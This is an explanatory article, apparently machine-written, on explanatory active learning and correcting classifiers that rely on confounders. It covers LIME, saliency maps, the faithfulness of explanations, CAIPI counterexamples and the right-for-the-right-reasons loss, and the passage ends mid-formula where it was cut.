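# Explanatory active learning: using a model's explanations to query human annotators

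## Active learning, explanations and models that are right for the wrong reasons

In explanatory active learning, a machine-learning model picks an unlabelled example and shows a human annotator its prediction and an explanation of that prediction. The annotator can correct either one, and the next round of training uses the corrections. The method grew out of active learning, in which the model also picks the examples but the annotator supplies only labels. Researchers added explanations because a model may give the right answer for the wrong reason, and labels alone may not fix that.

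In a well-known example from *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used 20 photographs to train a classifier to tell huskies from wolves. They picked the photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. Snow was a confounder, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it.

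The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors, on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow, suggested that the classifier was relying on snow. Ten of the students trusted it, and only 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the same photographs with the patches that had driven each prediction, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. Some of the change may have come from the students taking a second look, but probably not most of it.

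More photographs from the same source would not have helped much. The rules "snow means wolf" and "this shape of face means wolf" give the same answer on any photograph that follows the pattern, so even an accurate label for that photograph cannot be used to tell them apart. That requires labelled photographs that break the pattern. If only one photograph in a hundred does, the snow rule scores 99% on a fresh test set from the same source, and the developer has little reason to look further.

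The same thing can happen by accident. Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, using a much-studied collection of online newsgroup posts. It scored 94.0% on test messages from that collection but 57.3% on a new set of web pages about the two subjects, where guessing would score 50%. Its predictions relied partly on the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion but appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them from the atheism group. When the researchers removed many such clues by hand and retrained the classifier, its score fell to 88.6% on the old messages and rose to 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing between the two classifiers by test accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

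Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that the horse was reading cues in the questioner's posture, so it failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. Medical models have the same problem. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites work in which covering the lungs in chest X-rays did not change how well certain models detected COVID-19. A confounder can even make a model appear to improve. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to the "happy" clips in a set of emotional speech recordings, and the model's score for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

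### The active learning loop

Labels cost money, especially when only an expert can supply them, and active learning is meant to get more out of each one. In its common, pool-based form, the learner starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It fits a model to the labelled examples, uses the model to choose an example from the pool, and queries the annotator for its label. It then adds the example to the labelled set, refits the model and chooses again, until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

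Lewis and Gale (1994) proposed uncertainty sampling in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. With two classes, the method queries the example whose estimated probability is closest to 0.5. Suppose the husky classifier has three photographs left in its pool, with these invented probabilities.

| Photograph | Probability of "wolf" | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf in deep snow | 0.97 | 0.47 |
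| Husky on pale sand | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Husky on grass | 0.08 | 0.42 |

Of the three, the learner queries only the husky on sand, because the model is nearly evenly split between the two labels there and either label would change the model most.

Active learning can save a great deal of labelling work on some problems. Lewis and Gale used it to sort news headlines into rare categories. If one text in a thousand belongs to a category, a random sample of 500 will usually contain no members. They began each run with three known members and let the classifier choose four headlines at a time to be labelled, from about 319,000, for 249 rounds. The classifier reached a given level of performance with up to 500 times fewer labels than random sampling needed.

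The rule can overlook the images that would reveal a confounder, though. A model might give a husky in deep snow a probability of 0.96 for "wolf". Labelling that photograph would expose the fault, but the model's high confidence puts it near the bottom of the ranking for queries. Lewis and Gale themselves warned that a single classifier underestimates its true uncertainty. Even the query about the husky on sand may do little good, since a model can fit the new label by learning to tell sand from snow, which makes it better at detecting snow.

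The annotator is not in a position to notice this either. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) describe active learning as essentially a black box, in which the annotator finds out nothing about what the model has learned or how the labels have affected it.

### LIME and saliency maps

An explanation partly shows how a model reaches its predictions. Most methods in this field use local explanations, which account for one prediction at a time, for example with a map of the pixels or words that drove it. A global explanation summarises the model's behaviour over all inputs, perhaps as a short list of rules.

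The students in the husky experiment saw local explanations from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. LIME treats the classifier as a sealed unit and probes it from outside:

1. Divide the picture into patches of similar pixels. For a text, the units are words.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
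3. Run every copy through the classifier and record the probability that comes back.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how closely it resembles the original.
5. Fit a small linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the list of patches left visible, and read off its coefficients.

In symbols, step 5 looks for the coefficients *w* that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z′)²

where *z* is an altered copy, *z′* is a string of ones and zeros recording which patches remain, *f(z)* is the classifier's probability and *π(z)* is the copy's weight. That weight is exp(−D²/σ²), so it shrinks quickly as the distance *D* from the original grows, at a rate set by σ. A cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the result short enough to read.

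Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.95 for "wolf". Hiding the animal's head lowers that to 0.93 and hiding its legs to 0.94, but hiding the snow lowers it to 0.15. The fitted coefficients are about 0.80 for the snow and 0.02 and 0.01 for the two parts of the wolf. An annotator with no training in statistics can see that the classifier is relying on the snow instead of the animal.

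Saliency maps reach a similar picture by calculus. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel:

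w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at the image in question.

The map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, using the largest value across the colour channels. A tiny change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network, whereas in 2016 LIME needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network. However, the method requires access to the network's internals, and a map of absolute values does not show whether a pixel counted for or against the class.

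### Whether the explanation is true

LIME and saliency maps are post-hoc explanations. A separate method computes them after the model has made its prediction, so they may misrepresent how the model made it. An explanation is faithful if it shows what the prediction depended on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and criticize researchers for often conflating the two.

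They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would show nothing about how the system reached any answer.

In explanatory active learning, an annotator who sees highlighted snow can judge whether snow is a good reason to answer "wolf", but not whether the classifier really used the snow. If it did not, the annotator's correction addresses a fault that the model does not have. Worse, the map could plausibly highlight the wolf's face when the classifier actually relies on snow, and the annotator would then make no correction.

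Checking whether an explanation is faithful therefore requires testing it against the model. One common test is to erase the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. Ribeiro and colleagues instead used LIME to explain simple classifiers that relied on at most ten words per text, so the true reasons were known. LIME recovered over 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple text classifiers, but weaker evidence that it is faithful to image networks. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, took a photograph that a network had labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability and hid everything except the patch that LIME ranked first. When they filled each hidden patch with its average colour, as LIME does, the probability was still 77%. When they used solid black instead, "Eskimo dog" was no longer among the top two predictions.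 Average colours leave the outlines of objects faintly visible, so patches that LIME counts as absent may still affect the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation short of the whole model will be perfectly faithful, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input. They think the faithfulness of self-explaining networks also needs to be tested, even though these networks compute their predictions from the same quantities they show as explanations.

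### Correcting the reasons

Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, add explanations to the active learning loop. The learner selects a query as before, but the annotator now sees the example, the predicted label and a local explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the annotator supplies the right label, as in ordinary active learning. If the prediction and the explanation are both right, there is nothing to correct. If the prediction is right but the explanation is bad, as when the model correctly predicts "wolf" because of the snow, a label can only confirm the prediction. The annotator therefore gives an explanation correction, a statement that the model relies on something irrelevant or, in some later systems, that it ignores something relevant. The learner uses the correction to update the model. CAIPI, Teso and Kersting's algorithm, does this by turning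 the correction into extra training examples.

Later work keeps the outline of this exchange but varies almost every part of it, from the form of the explanation to the way a correction enters the model. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (Younesian, 2026) applies the approach to neural networks that classify graphs (sets of linked nodes). Marking the relevant nodes takes an expert's time, so the method limits the number of graphs for which it requests correct explanations and selects those expected to be most useful.

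Teso and Kersting use "explanatory interactive learning" (XIL) for any setting in which people teach a model by responding to its explanations. Explanatory active learning is the part of XIL in which the model picks the examples. Other authors write "explainable" instead of "explanatory", as Teso and Kersting do once themselves. "Explanatory active learning" and "explainable active learning" refer to overlapping but different sets of methods. In some of them, the explanation only informs the annotator, and the model never receives the annotator's corrections to it, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether a paper's method uses such corrections.

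### Earlier ways of teaching with reasons

People had been giving reasons to learning algorithms for over a decade before CAIPI. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) trained a text classifier by asking users about words as well as documents. After each labelled document, the system listed ten words, the user ticked the relevant ones, and the system multiplied the values of those words by ten before retraining. Users took 2.8 seconds on average to judge a word and 14.3 to label a document. They also identified 65% of the twenty most informative words, compared with 38% for a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents.

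The gains were largest at the start. With seven labelled documents about Hurricane Mitch, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.04 to 0.60. These runs replayed word judgements that people had given earlier, so nobody was giving feedback live. People also missed some useful words. One participant dismissed "ct" as a clue to company earnings reports, and realised that it stood for cents only after reading the documents.

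Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked for reasons in a freer form, by having annotators highlight the phrases in a film review that justified calling it positive or negative. For each highlighted phrase, the researchers made a copy of the review with the phrase deleted and required the classifier to be less confident in its answer on the copy than on the original. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting took three of the four annotators roughly twice as long as labelling alone, and the fourth more than four times as long, so whether the reasons were worth the extra time depends on the annotator. Annotators explain their labels in this scheme, but they never find out what the classifier was relying on.

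*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presented EluciDebug, a prototype that let users correct a classifier through its explanations. It looked like an email program that sorted messages into folders, and it showed which words had led to each choice. Users could add or remove words, or drag a bar up or down to change a word's importance for a topic. The design followed seven principles. Explanations should be sound (true to the model) and complete, without overwhelming the user. Users should be able to act on an explanation directly and undo their changes, and the system should always honour their feedback and show even its small effects. Some of these principles conflict, and to keep explanations both complete and readable, EluciDebug started with a classifier that used only ten words.

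Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people half an hour each to improve a classifier that separated messages about hockey from messages about baseball, starting from ten labelled messages. Forty people used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations that accepted only labels. The EluciDebug group reached an average F1 score of 0.85, against 0.77 for the other group, despite labelling an average of 47 messages rather than 182. They also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked. But when the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group's classifiers scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. Labelling more messages can therefore work better than explaining when labels are quick and plentiful. The task had no strong confounder, though, and extra labels would be expected to help least when there is one.

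Two things separate EluciDebug from explanatory active learning. Its users chose for themselves which messages to look at. And it ran on a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates the probability of each word under each topic by counting:

P(word | topic) = (p + F) / (total of p and F over all words)

Here *F* is how often the word occurs in the topic's training messages, and *p* is a small number, usually 1, that stops the estimate from falling to zero. Dragging a bar upwards raised *p*, as if the word had occurred more often in those messages. A deep network has no such single number for "snow", so people have to correct its reasons in some other way.

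## CAIPI, which turns corrected explanations into training examples

CAIPI corrects a model by adding examples to its training data. When an annotator marks the snow in a photograph of a wolf as irrelevant, the algorithm copies the photograph, replaces the snow in each copy with something else, and labels the copies "wolf". In principle this works with any classifier that learns from labelled examples, including a deep network with no identifiable parameter for "snow". The name is short for caipirinha, a lime cocktail, because the original version uses LIME to generate its explanations.

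### The algorithm line by line

CAIPI starts with a small labelled set L, a large unlabelled pool U and a budget of T rounds. It needs an active learner, which fits models and selects queries, and an explainer, which explains predictions. Teso and Kersting treat both as black boxes, so a developer can replace either without changing the rest.

1. Fit a model *f* to L.
2. Select a query *x* from U, for example by uncertainty sampling.
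3. Compute the model's prediction, *ŷ = f(x)*.
4. Compute an explanation *ẑ* of that prediction.
5. Show *x*, *ŷ* and *ẑ* to the annotator.
6. Receive the true label *y* and, if the explanation is bad, a correction *C*.
7. Turn *C* into counterexamples.
8. Add the labelled query and the counterexamples to L.
9. Remove the query from U, along with any counterexample that happens to be there.
10. Refit *f* and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

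Without steps 3, 4 and 7, this would be ordinary active learning. The three possible cases in step 6 add different things to the training set.

| Case | What the annotator supplies | What joins the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Right for the right reasons | Nothing | The query with its predicted label |
| Wrong | The correct label | The query with its corrected label |
| Right for the wrong reasons | An explanation correction | The query with its predicted label, plus counterexamples |

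When the prediction is wrong, Teso and Kersting assume that the explanation is wrong too, so they ask the annotator only for the correct label. This assumption is debatable, since a classifier can base its prediction on an animal's face and still be wrong. The rule also prevents annotators from correcting faults they can see in an explanation. If the classifier calls a husky "wolf" because of the snow, the annotator can correct only the label. Such cases should be common, because uncertainty sampling favours queries near a probability of 0.5, where a model with accurate probabilities is wrong about half the time.

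In their experiments a correction is a set of components, such as words or pixels, that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant:

C = { j : |w_j| > 0 and the annotator believes that component j is irrelevant }

Here *w_j* is the coefficient that LIME gives to component *j*. The annotator can therefore remove components from the explanation but can't add any. If the classifier ignores the wolf's face, the annotator can't point that out with this kind of correction. LIME also shows only the top few components, so the annotator won't see an irrelevant one that ranks just below the cut-off unless it appears in a later query.

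Early in training, the explanations may be bad enough to confuse people. Teso and Kersting (2018) point out in their preprint, *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, that a model fitted to a handful of examples can produce arbitrarily poor explanations. These give the annotator plenty to correct, but they also draw attention to the wrong parts of the query. They suggest hiding explanations for the first few rounds, though none of the preprint's experiments tests this.

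### From a correction to counterexamples

For every component in *C*, the set of components that the annotator marked, CAIPI makes *c* copies of the query, where the developer chooses *c*. Each copy keeps the query's label and all its components except the marked one, which gets a random value, an alternative value, or the value it has in another training example of the same class. Each correction adds c × |C| examples, where |C| is the number of marked components. These examples contradict the model's reason for its answer but not the answer itself.

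Suppose a classifier correctly assigns this invented message to the atheism group: "Posting again: Keith sees no evidence for a deity." LIME gives "Posting" a coefficient of 0.30, "Keith" 0.15, "evidence" 0.06 and "deity" 0.05. The annotator strikes out "Posting" and "Keith", so |C| = 2. With c = 3, CAIPI adds 3 × 2 = 6 messages.

| Word replaced | The three new messages |
|---|---|
| Posting | "Thursday again: Keith sees no evidence for a deity"; the same with "Window"; the same with "Seven" |
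| Keith | "Posting again: Laura sees no evidence for a deity"; the same with "Garden"; the same with "Tuesday" |

All six copies keep the original's label, "atheism". But each copy changes only one word, so "Posting" still appears in four of the seven messages, namely the original and the three copies that replaced "Keith". A classifier that counts words, like the naive Bayes classifier in EluciDebug, could well rely on "Posting" more than before. Marking more words makes this worse, because each marked word remains in all the copies made for the others.

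Another weakness of replacing a component with its value from the same class is that the new value may contain the same confounder. If every wolf in the training set stands in snow, the snow will be replaced with more snow, and the classifier will learn nothing from the copy. When a confounder is this strong, the new value has to come from outside the class.

### Why the copies push a weight towards zero

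Teso and Kersting justify the method with a linear max-margin classifier, better known as a support vector machine. With two features, the classifier computes

f(x) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + b

and predicts "wolf" if the result is positive and "husky" if it is negative. Let φ₁ measure the shape of the face, which is relevant, and φ₂ the amount of snow, which is not. If *y* is +1 for wolves and −1 for huskies, training requires y · f(x) ≥ 1 for every example. Among all the weights that satisfy this, it picks those with the smallest w₁² + w₂², which gives the widest possible gap between the classes. Examples for which y · f(x) is exactly 1 lie on the margin, and they alone determine the result.

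The direct way to make the classifier ignore snow would be to require w₂ = 0. Geometrically, this makes the weight vector orthogonal to the snow axis. Counterexamples approximate the same requirement using data. Take two copies of one wolf, with the same face but different amounts of snow, *s* and *s′*. If both lie on the margin, then

w₁φ₁ + w₂s + b = 1

w₁φ₁ + w₂s′ + b = 1

and subtracting one from the other leaves w₂(s − s′) = 0. Since the two amounts differ, w₂ must be zero.

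The condition that both copies lie on the margin is strong, as a small invented example shows. The training set has one wolf, with a face value of 1 and a snow value of 3, and one husky, with values of −1 and −3. The table gives the weights after training on these two alone and after training with one counterexample added.

| Counterexample | Weight on face | Weight on snow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 |
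| Wolf with a snow value of 0 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Wolf with a snow value of −3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At first the classifier gives snow three times the weight of the face. Adding a counterexample with a snow value of 0 halves that ratio but leaves some weight on snow, because only the new wolf lies on the margin and the original lies well beyond it. With a value of −3, both wolves lie on the margin and the weight on snow falls to zero. One counterexample can therefore be enough if its random value is extreme, and making several copies raises the chance that one of them has such a value. The preprint proposes, as future work, generating only the counterexamples that would affect the current model.

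Teso and Kersting acknowledge that more direct methods, such as a penalty on the network's gradients, may work better in practice. They used copies because these require no access to the internals of the model or the explainer.

### Clothes with planted patches

The largest effect they report comes from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. They added a four-by-four-pixel patch to a randomly chosen corner of every picture. The patch's shade depended on the class in the training pictures, which made it a confounder, but was random in the test pictures. The counterexamples were copies of the training pictures with the patch's pixels randomised.

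| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| 1 counterexample per picture | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 counterexamples per picture | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| 5 counterexamples per picture | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 89.8% | 85.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the first copy. Going from three copies to five adds less than a point, and five copies beat the gradient penalty by only half a point. Training accuracy falls because the network can no longer get the answer from the patch.

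This is good evidence that counterexamples can remove a confounder, but it doesn't test explanatory active learning. Teso and Kersting themselves call the setting passive. The network chose no queries, and nobody looked at an explanation to check whether it was using the patch. Instead, a program used the known location of every patch to randomise it in copies of every training picture. With five copies of each picture, the training set became six times as large. A person would have had to mark tens of thousands of pictures to supply the same corrections. Slany (2025), in *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, obscures this by describing the experiment as if counterexamples were added only when an explanation pointed to the patch.

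### Two rules that fit the same labels

Teso and Kersting ran the full loop on the colors problem. Each image is a five-by-five grid of pixels in four colours. An image is positive if its four corners all have the same colour, or if the three middle pixels of its top row all have different colours. The dataset contains only images that satisfy both rules or neither, so the labels can't show which rule is intended.

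The researchers treated each rule in turn as the intended one. They used a simulated annotator, a program that answers queries from stored ground truth. The program crossed out every highlighted pixel that the intended rule did not use, and CAIPI recoloured those pixels in every way consistent with the label. Because LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction, they ran LIME ten times per query and kept the pixels that appeared most often in its explanations.

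They compared two support vector machines, one L2 and one L1, using features that recorded whether the two pixels in each of 300 pairs had the same colour. An L2 machine keeps the sum of the squared weights small, which tends to spread weight over every feature that helps. An L1 machine keeps the sum of their absolute values small, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. To see which rule a machine had learned, they measured how much of each rule's ideal weights its own weights contained.

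Corrections had little effect on the L2 machine, which kept using both rules. Without corrections, the L1 machine tended towards the top-row rule, which needs fewer pairs of pixels. Corrections that favoured the corner rule moved it clearly towards that rule, and corrections that favoured the top-row rule helped it learn that rule faster. Teso and Kersting conclude that corrections can steer a model as long as it can represent the intended rule cleanly.

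The L2 result does not fit well with the argument about margins, even though that argument describes this kind of linear max-margin classifier. Part of the reason may be that recolouring one pixel affects up to 24 pairs. If two copies both lie on the margin, it follows only that the weights on the changed pairs cancel out, and each of those weights can still be far from zero. This could not happen in the two-feature case, where only the snow feature changed.

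### Messages about atheism and Christianity

The third experiment used the newsgroup messages on which Ribeiro and colleagues had found a classifier relying on the word "Posting". A logistic regression, which is a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, selected its queries by uncertainty sampling. LIME highlighted words, and a simulated annotator struck out the irrelevant ones. The learner used these corrections through a version of Zaidan and colleagues' method for highlighted phrases, adapted to irrelevant words.

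The model that received corrections gave better explanations throughout, for both its queries and test messages, than the same model trained on labels alone. Better explanations were those that more closely matched a list of relevant words, about a fifth of the vocabulary. The researchers chose these words by feature selection, a statistical procedure that keeps the most useful words for a task. The list could itself contain confounders, because a word that goes with one group by accident may be very useful for predicting the label. The researchers had also removed the message headers, where "Posting" came from. The experiment therefore shows that corrections can bring a model's explanations closer to a chosen list, but not that they remove the kind of clue that fooled the earlier classifier.

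The simulated annotators also had an easier job than a person would. They never gave a wrong label, overlooked an irrelevant word or struck out a relevant one. For each message, LIME showed exactly as many words as were relevant according to the list, a number nobody would know in practice. Teso and Kersting note that real corrections may be incomplete or noisy and suggest giving the counterexamples less weight in that case.

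None of these experiments can separate the benefit of showing explanations from the benefit of collecting information about features, because the comparison model received neither. A third group, in which annotators marked irrelevant words without seeing which ones the classifier had used, would have settled the question. If that group's classifiers did equally well for the same effort, the explanations would have added nothing to the training. Explanations could help by directing annotators to the mistakes the classifier is actually making, but they could also hurt, because annotators can only correct what the explanations show.

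### Seventeen students and three versions of one training session

People took part only in a questionnaire about trust. Teso and Kersting recruited 17 undergraduates from an introductory course on deep learning and told them that a black-and-white image of three by three pixels is positive if its two top corners are white. The students then followed three training sessions of five rounds each. In every round they saw an image, the model's prediction and the label from a knowledgeable annotator.

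All three sessions used the same images, predictions and labels. The model was wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. The first session had no explanations. The second highlighted the two pixels most relevant to each prediction, which were the two top corners from the fourth round onwards. In the third, the highlights never settled on the corners. After each session, the 17 students answered three yes-or-no questions. The table shows how many answered yes.

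| Question | No explanations | Highlights reach the right rule | Highlights never reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system learn to classify images correctly? | 11 | 13 | 5 |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Would you like to check it on ten random images? | 14 | 12 | 7 |

Bad explanations had a larger effect than good ones. After seeing good highlights, only two more students believed that the system classified images correctly, which could easily be chance in a group this small. Bad highlights cut the number from 11 to 5, although the predictions were the same. Fewer students then wanted to check the system further, which Teso and Kersting interpret as firm distrust.

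That seems a sensible reaction to a model that gets two answers right while relying on the wrong pixels. But the students had been told the rule, so they only had to compare the highlights with it. They couldn't tell whether the highlights were faithful, and weren't asked to. They also watched someone else supply the labels and made no corrections themselves. The study supports the claim that explanations affect trust in a model during training, but it doesn't show whether people can improve the model by correcting its explanations.

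### CAIPI on medical scans

In *CAIPI in Practice*, Slany, Ott and colleagues (2022) built an interface so that doctors could run the loop without knowing machine learning. It shows a scan and the model's prediction, and a button brings up the LIME explanation. The user then clicks one of three buttons, one for each of CAIPI's three cases. Choosing "right for the wrong reasons" opens a drawing mode in which the user marks the parts of the scan that should matter.

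They changed the algorithm in two ways and tested it on telling CT scans of the chest from scans of the abdomen. First, users also corrected the explanation when the prediction was wrong, which the original algorithm did not ask them to do. Second, the counterexamples kept only the relevant part of the scan, which the program enlarged or shrank, rotated and moved. Each run began with 100 labelled scans and made one query per round for 100 rounds, with 0, 1, 3 or 5 counterexamples per correction.

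The number of counterexamples made no clear difference to test accuracy. When counterexamples came only from correct predictions with bad explanations, the best accuracy in a run was 96.0% with none, 94.5% with three and 96.8% with five. When they also came from wrong predictions, it was 96.8% with none and 97.5% with five. On a second task, telling pullovers from T-shirts, a run with no counterexamples scored highest. The explanations didn't improve either. On the scans, the area LIME highlighted overlapped with the correct area by about 40% to 45% in every setting.

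The same network reached 94.7% when trained on 14,000 scans, and Slany and colleagues cite it as a strength of CAIPI that 200 scans plus counterexamples did as well. But the runs without counterexamples also matched that result, so the corrections can't explain why 200 scans were enough. Active learning may explain it, or the task may be so easy that any 200 scans would do. A comparison with randomly chosen scans could have settled this.

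They attribute the lack of effect to the images having no planted confounder, which left hardly any room to improve on active learning alone. That is plausible, and it limits where the method can be useful, since a correction helps only if the model is relying on a bad reason. The altered copies may also have done some harm, because they showed organs in odd positions, while nearly all the test scans were centred.

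### When counterexamples fail

A mathematical argument points the same way. Slany later analysed counterexamples for random forests, which classify by a majority vote among many decision trees. A known upper bound on a forest's error is

ρ(1 − s²) / s²

where ρ is the average correlation between the trees and *s* is their average strength, meaning how well they predict on their own. Counterexamples repeat the relevant features of a single query, so they don't make the trees less alike. They make the trees stronger only if that query resembles the rest of the data. For an unusual query, then, the extra copies may not lower the bound at all. Slany proposes checking each query first and making no counterexamples for outliers. In a simulation, the check could tell helpful counterexamples from unhelpful ones.

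A few copies added in an early round may also carry too little weight to affect the final model, a problem that Slany calls catastrophic feedback forgetting. Adding many more copies would not solve the problem, because they would eventually outweigh the original training data.

FairCAIPI, one of the variants in Slany's thesis, uses the same loop to correct unfair decisions based on tables of personal data. If an explanation shows that a credit model relied on an applicant's sex, the system adds copies of the application to the training data with that entry randomised. Slany also describes versions that use generative models to produce more realistic counterexamples. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) applies CAIPI to photographs of people.

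Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) made the most thorough comparison with other ways of using corrections in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, testing counterexamples against five methods that build the corrections into the training objective. On their version of Fashion-MNIST with planted patches, counterexamples raised test accuracy from 58.3% to 87.7%, close to the 89.1% that the network reached without patches. When the corrections marked arbitrary parts of the picture instead, accuracy changed by about one point. The gain therefore comes from marking the right place and not from extra training pictures alone, which the 2019 experiment had not shown.

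Counterexamples raised accuracy by only 3.4 points when the correction covered part of the patch, compared with 29.4 points when it covered all of it. The other five methods each still gained between 12 and 24 points with partial corrections. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the counterexamples' smaller gain to the rest of the patch remaining in the copies, just as "Posting" remained in half of the copies of the newsgroup message. A person marking a confounder by hand will often miss some of it, so this weakness could matter a great deal outside simulations.

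They also tried photographs of skin lesions, some of which contain coloured patches that were not added for the experiment. With counterexamples, accuracy went from 88.4% to 87.5%. The counterexamples also did little to stop the network using the patches. A score for how strongly LIME's explanations highlight the confounder fell only from 63.6% to 61.5% on the lesions, compared with a fall from 57.6% to 31.1% on the clothes.

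Counterexamples also required the most corrections of the six methods, considerably more than the few dozen that a penalty on the network's gradients needed to overcome the planted patches. This is a serious drawback for a method meant to save annotators' time, and Friedrich and colleagues suggest combining counterexamples with a penalty.

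## Plant disease images and penalties on wrong explanations

A developer can also put an explanation correction into the training objective, leaving the training examples unchanged. The objective then penalises the model whenever it relies on something the annotator has marked as irrelevant. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) tried this on a network that recognised diseased leaves by the jelly they lay on, which made it seem to detect plant disease almost perfectly.

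### Leaf discs on agar

The disease was Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal infection that is the most destructive leaf disease of sugar beet. The researchers inoculated plants by spraying them with spores, cut discs two centimetres wide from the leaves of inoculated and untreated plants, and laid the discs on agar, a nutrient jelly. They photographed each disc on five consecutive days with a hyperspectral camera. An ordinary camera records three colours, while this one recorded narrow bands of light from 380 to 1,010 nanometres, a range that extends into the infrared. The dataset had 2,410 images, 504 of healthy discs and 1,906 of inoculated ones. Only about half of the inoculated discs had visible spots.

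The researchers trained a convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters, to tell the two groups apart. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two groups, was 99%. Another network, which used only three colours, reached about 89%. All five images of a disc went into either the training data or the test data, so neither network could score well by memorising individual discs. The 99% looked suspiciously high because people can't tell an inoculated disc without spots from a healthy one in an ordinary photograph.

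To find out what the network was using, the researchers turned to GradCAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping). It works on the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a set of feature maps. These are coarse grids in which each cell records how strongly one learned feature is present in one area of the image. GradCAM first works out how much each map matters for a class:

α_k = (1/P) · Σ ∂s/∂A_k(i, j)

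Here *s* is the class score, *A_k(i, j)* is the value of map *k* in one cell, and *P* is the number of cells. It then adds up the maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σ α_k · A_k)

In a made-up example, one map responds to leaf spots and has a weight of 0.2 for "inoculated", while another responds to agar and has a weight of 0.9. A cell over a leaf spot, where the spot map has a value of 2 and the agar map 0, scores 0.4. A cell over the agar, where the spot map has a value of 0 and the agar map 2, scores 1.8. The heatmap is therefore brightest on the agar when it is stretched back to the size of the image.

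Schramowski and colleagues had used LIME in their experiments with counterexamples, but they chose GradCAM for the leaves because it had passed published sanity checks. These checks test whether a network's saliency maps change when its learned weights are replaced with random ones. A map that stays the same can't reflect what the network has learned. LIME's explanation of the same prediction can also change from run to run. On hyperspectral images, GradCAM shows which wavelengths the network used. It is also built from derivatives inside the network, which training can act on directly.

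The researchers grouped the heatmaps by similarity and found that the hyperspectral network used two strategies. It used large areas of the leaf when it classified a disc as healthy, but used the agar when it classified a disc as inoculated, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar was a real clue, since it reflected light differently under inoculated leaves than under healthy ones. Plant physiologists looked at the predictions and heatmaps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason.

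### The "right for the right reasons" loss

The penalty they used comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. A network learns by adjusting its parameters to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and Ross and colleagues gave that number three terms:

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk · log p_nk + λ₁ · Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ · Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the label loss, which is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability. Here *y_nk* is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *p_nk* is the probability the model gives class *k* for that example.

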